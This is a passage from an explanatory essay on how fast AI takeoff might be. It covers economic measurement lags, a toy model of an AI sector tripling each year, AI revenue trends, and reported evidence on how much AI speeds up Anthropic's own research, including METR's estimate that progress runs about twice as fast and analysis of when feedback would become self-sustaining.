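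### Motors and shopping baskets

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example of a technology that took decades to raise productivity much. American factories began to use electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large productivity gains came only in the 1920s. At first, factory owners used one big motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which often required a new building.

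The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson expect something similar from AI. Companies have to retrain their staff and reorganise their work before they benefit much. Official statistics include the cost of these changes but leave out much of what they produce, such as new procedures and skills. The statistics can therefore understate productivity at first and overstate it later. Other economists have argued that a major new technology can even reduce output for a while, because adjusting to it is so expensive.

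Slow adoption could delay both a four-year doubling of output and a one-year doubling, so the four-year doubling could still come first. But slow adoption also makes output a late signal of AI progress. If AI keeps improving at its usual pace while companies reorganise, the systems in laboratories could be several generations ahead of those whose effects show up in the statistics.

The way statisticians measure output can hide progress too. Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI can make and half on goods that it can't. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, the same basket costs 55 percent of its old price, so people can buy about 1.8 times as much. If it becomes ten thousand times cheaper, a further thousandfold improvement, they can still buy only about 2.0 times as much. Statisticians update the basket as spending changes, so the real figures would differ, but goods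 that have become almost free still get little weight.

### A sector that triples every year

Even a takeoff that meets the criterion could look sudden to people watching total output. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is AI output plus everyone else's. Everyone else's output stays at 100, while AI output starts at just over 1 and triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the past year |
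|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling begins in year 4, when AI produces as much as the rest of the economy. Output grows 1.98 times in the four years before that, just short of the doubling the criterion requires. If the rest of the economy grows by 3 percent a year, output grows about 2.2 times and meets the criterion, so the result depends on growth that has nothing to do with AI. People would experience almost the same thing in both cases, one unusual year followed by two extraordinary ones.

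The result also depends on how fast AI output grows. If it quadrupled every year while the rest of the economy still grew by 3 percent, total output would rise by only about two thirds in the four years before the first one-year doubling. Total output would double in those four years only if AI output grew no faster than a little over threefold a year.

Christiano has used this model, but he thinks it makes takeoff look faster than it would be, because people and AI systems together produce more than the sum of what each could produce alone. This would make AI valuable before it can do whole jobs. Someone who thinks the last few human tasks limit everything else, as in the arithmetic of bottlenecks, would expect less benefit before full automation.

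He has raised his estimate of the chance that output will fail to meet his criterion from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. In most of the failures he imagines, output narrowly misses the criterion, and he gives less than a 10 percent chance to a sudden jump of the kind Yudkowsky describes. He also thinks that some reasonable measures of output would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending on how they value AI research compared with other mental work.

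### Revenue and ordinary growth

Since total output reacts late, Christiano has looked at AI companies' revenue for earlier evidence. He guessed that general-purpose AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023, and perhaps $10 billion two or three years later. Revenue has since gone well beyond that. He thinks the takeoff will very probably meet his criterion if revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars before output explodes. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the takeoff meets the criterion will depend on how one values investment in future AI.

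Christiano argues that the growth in AI revenue already counts against a sudden takeoff. Suppose people who expect one think that annual revenue will reach somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion before the explosion, with each tenfold step equally likely. Revenue of $1 billion is two of the six steps up that range, so they gave a two-thirds chance of getting that far. Christiano considered it practically certain, so the odds should shift towards his view by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion, four steps up, the factor is 3.

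A critic replied that a belief in sudden takeoff implies nothing about how much ordinary AI software will sell. The translation industry was worth about $60 billion a year, and computers had been translating for decades, so nobody should have expected AI revenue to stay below $1 billion. The reply is convincing for small amounts but gets weaker as revenue grows, because a claim that AI will have little effect before the explosion has to imply some upper limit on revenue.

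World output is still growing by roughly 3 percent a year, far too slowly to double in four years, but we would expect that at present on either view. World output is somewhat over $100 trillion a year, so AI revenue of $100 billion would be about a thousandth of it. If we count revenue as output and assume it triples every year from that level, AI would add about 0.2 percentage points to world growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second, 1.8 in the third, 5 in the fourth, 15 in the fifth and nearly 40 in the sixth. Economists could easily mistake the first two increases for normal variation.

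Professional forecasters don't seem to expect anything like this. Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence, across countries and periods, that it rises by a constant amount, so its percentage growth rate falls as productivity grows. Most growth theory assumes that the percentage stays constant. In the growth equation, their finding means that b is −1 for productivity.

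They also found that professional productivity forecasts match constant additions better than exponential growth. The forecasters therefore expect productivity growth to slow in percentage terms, with no run-up. This doesn't directly contradict Roodman's result, because output can accelerate when productivity doesn't, for instance if population growth speeds up, and because his data cover a far longer period.

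The additive pattern is a good reason to expect ordinary growth as long as the economy works the way it has until now. It is much weaker evidence about an economy in which machines do most of the research. While AI is still a thousandth of the economy, a forecaster who relied on past productivity would make almost the same prediction for next year whether or not AI was tripling every year and would soon make up most of the economy.

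## How much AI now speeds up AI research

Nobody ever tried Yudkowsky's experiment on Intel's engineers, so the argument over how much better computers speed up chip design rested on guesses. AI companies have started to publish figures on how much AI speeds up their own work. The most detailed come from Anthropic and cover the code its engineers write, the work they finish, some of the research they do and the pace at which its models improve. The gain is much smaller for the pace of model improvement than for writing code.

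### Eight times as much code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude edit and run programs itself. The number of lines of code each engineer added per day stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times as high.

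Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code, not their value. Engineers also use AI to write code for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error to a thousandth of its earlier rate. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Probably nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes were useful but did not save Anthropic four years of research.

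Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled what eight times as much code implies for the speed of research, in a personal post that some of his colleagues disagree with. The discussion of his model considers a limiting case in which coding used to take half of engineers' time and every line still needs as much planning and testing as before. Engineers could then at most double their output, even if writing code took no time. Since Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code, they must be doing less of the other work for each line, or using many of the lines for less important things.

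A milder assumption is that code and other work have equal weight, with an elasticity of substitution of one. Eight times as much code, with the same amount of other work, would then produce √8, or about 2.8, times as much output.

### Tasks with a known goal

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

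Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that they don't apply to real training runs. Cunningham and colleagues explain why such gains can run out. If software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, no human or AI researcher can do more than double that efficiency. Parts that AI can't improve may also limit the overall gain. If two processes each use half the computing power in a training run, and AI makes one of them 52 times as efficient, the run still needs 51 percent of the original computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up while AI works on the parts it is good at and then slows down.

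They also find mixed results in the technical reports that companies publish with their models. The models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but rarely solve complex debugging problems.

Anthropic has also tested AI on more open-ended research by giving a team of Claude agents a problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The scale ran from what the weak supervisor could do alone to what the strong model could do after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent of it in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 worth of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and much of the difficulty of research lies in finding a problem that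 is worth solving and has a trustworthy score. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Another of Anthropic's tests is closer to that kind of judgement. The company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked several models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Claude's judgement has probably improved, but the 64 percent doesn't mean that it is better than a researcher's, because the test only included moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

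### What employees think they gain

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, employees who used the company's most capable internal model put their gain at about 12 times on average. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

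METR considered the October answers very weak evidence. Employees gave them in informal polls with little thought, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR (2026) had already raised similar doubts in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It objected to a staff survey because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to judge such gains accurately.

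METR's own survey of technical workers has the same weakness. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027 (METR, 2026). METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew how often people overestimate the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an influential 2025 study by Becker and co-authors that found AI had made software developers less productive.

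### Two years of progress in one

The estimate mentioned earlier, that Anthropic's models improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

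METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, it judges that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

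Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do.

The estimated acceleration also depends on which of Anthropic's models are included, and three of the newest have not been released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration in its technical report on Haiku 5.5, and that METR got a higher figure because it had data from newer models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), points out that the results from the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change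 of pace. The unreleased models make that explanation harder to believe.

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain how long it has lasted. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7.

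| Stage | Measurement | Gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Lines per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times | Ignores what the lines are worth |
| One fixed task | Speed of training code after Claude rewrites it | 52 times | Depends on the original code |
| Individual work | Anthropic employees' own estimates in 2026 | 4 times in March, 12 times in October | Quick guesses by users |
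| Ability of models | Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times | Covers mostly tasks that are easy to check |

The last two rows are compatible if AI speeds up about half of the work that determines progress. If AI makes that half 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, its share of the work has to be 45 percent for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. If AI makes it 4 times as fast, the share has to be 55 percent. This is only arithmetic, but it shows that employees could be roughly right about their own work even though the company has sped up much less.

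Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces so much code. The company now also has an automated reviewer, which would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past incidents on its website.

METR lists further weaknesses in its estimate. The tests in the index may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the current pace look more impressive. Before the report came out, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

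### When one gain pays for the next

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, that progress may not sustain itself. Suppose researchers unexpectedly find an improvement worth ten points on an index of AI ability. Without any more staff or computer chips, the better AI then helps them find another improvement they would otherwise have missed, which leads to a third, and so on. Whether progress sustains itself depends on the size of each gain relative to the previous one, a ratio much like k in Fermi's pile.

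| Each gain compared with the last | Successive gains in points | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, … | 20 |
| Equal | 10, 10, 10, 10, … | No limit |
| A fifth larger | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3, … | No limit, and every round adds more |

In the first row, AI doubles the value of whatever people discover. If people keep making discoveries at their usual rate, progress eventually becomes twice as fast as it would be without AI. But the extra gains depend on people's discoveries, so they die away if people stop making them. In the last row, the process speeds up without further help. AI could therefore have doubled Anthropic's pace with feedback only half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself.

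Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, estimate that AI's acceleration of its own progress would become self-sustaining if each one-point gain on Epoch's index made research at least 15 percent more productive. By self-sustaining, they mean that the acceleration could continue without any growth in the number of researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. The threshold comes from two estimates. The first is that AI algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the staff and computing power behind the research have also tripled. They infer that efficiency rises in proportion to research effort. The second is that it takes about 15 percent more efficient algorithms to raise a model's score by one point. A 15 percent gain in research productivity would therefore be enough to raise the score by another point.

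They compare this with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released together with Claude Code. If AI brought no clear benefit at the start of that period and made researchers four times as productive by the end, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent, since sixteen increases of 9 percent compound to a roughly fourfold gain. The feedback is then about 0.6, well below 1.

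This result depends on very uncertain numbers. The fourfold gain is the employees' estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point was worth only about 4 percent. On the other hand, the average could understate the value of recent points. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points and none from the first eight, each of the later points was worth 19 percent, which is above the threshold.

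The threshold could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues took their figure for algorithms from a 2024 estimate of pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho, in which efficiency across the whole development process rises tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs still only triple, the return on research is about twice as high and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so the same 9 percent would be enough to pass it.

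Two members of the team express similar reservations in a note for METR (2026). They describe their calculation as a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, which is what a test like Yudkowsky's would measure.

Naam, who in 2010 used Intel as an example of self-improvement without runaway growth, is more sceptical about AI. He estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If so, each gain in the example now produces another only 10 to 20 percent as large, and AI speeds up progress by 11 to 25 percent. That agrees with only the bottom of METR's range. If Anthropic is progressing 1.3 times as fast as before and 80 percent of the increase comes from AI, each gain produces another a little under 20 percent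 as large. The figure is 40 percent if Anthropic is progressing twice as fast, and just over 50 percent if three times as fast.

All of these values are below 1, but they could be too low. Better AI takes time to affect research, so the present pace may not yet reflect the full benefit of the latest models. Naam made his estimate before METR's report came out, and he accepts that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

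Other people emphasise what AI already contributes. As Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that AI systems were doing more and more of the work on their own successors, and he urged AI companies to slow down. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, says AI is speeding up its research but that it is hard to say exactly how much. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

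These views are compatible with the calculations by Cunningham and colleagues. AI can greatly speed up research long before its feedback reaches 1, and in the example it must do so if the feedback rises slowly enough. The disagreement is about how fast the feedback is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI evidently expects a lot from this kind of help, but the benefit may not have grown a hundredfold too.

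### The run-up so far

AI has therefore taken on more of AI research before any intelligence explosion, in roughly the way Tyler expected. At Anthropic, AI took over most of the coding first and then many well-defined experiments, while people still choose the problems and decide which results to trust. But gradual replacement can be quick, as when Claude's share of the code rose from a few percent to more than 80 percent in about fifteen months.

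The same history would also fit a sharp acceleration later, because a steady increase in feedback would bring modest gains at first and enormous ones at the end. In the example, progress is about 1.7 times as fast with feedback of 0.4, 2.5 times as fast with 0.6 and 5 times as fast with 0.8. Another increase of 0.2 brings the feedback to 1, where progress no longer needs people.

The feedback could equally stop rising well before that, for example because large experiments need more computing power. Anthropic accepts that bigger models and more data might not be able to replace human judgement about which research to pursue. But it argues that most progress in AI comes from small improvements, which Claude is good at, and that major new ideas arrive years apart. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible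 bottlenecks several times during its work and has no confidence in this conclusion.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI needs only the narrow ones to speed up its own development, so AI research could accelerate while the economy did not, and the acceleration would not be visible in economic data. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment in their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three.

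Outsiders can't see everything in the laboratories either. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic has promised to take additional security measures once AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said it had not reached this level. Brinsa reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was a speedup factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

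METR's figures imply that three months later AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, with a wide margin of error. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. People outside the company can't settle the matter because they haven't seen most of the evidence. McCandlish defends withholding it, arguing that other developers could go faster too if Anthropic revealed what was driving the acceleration. A company therefore has more reason to hide such details as it gets better at speeding up its own research.
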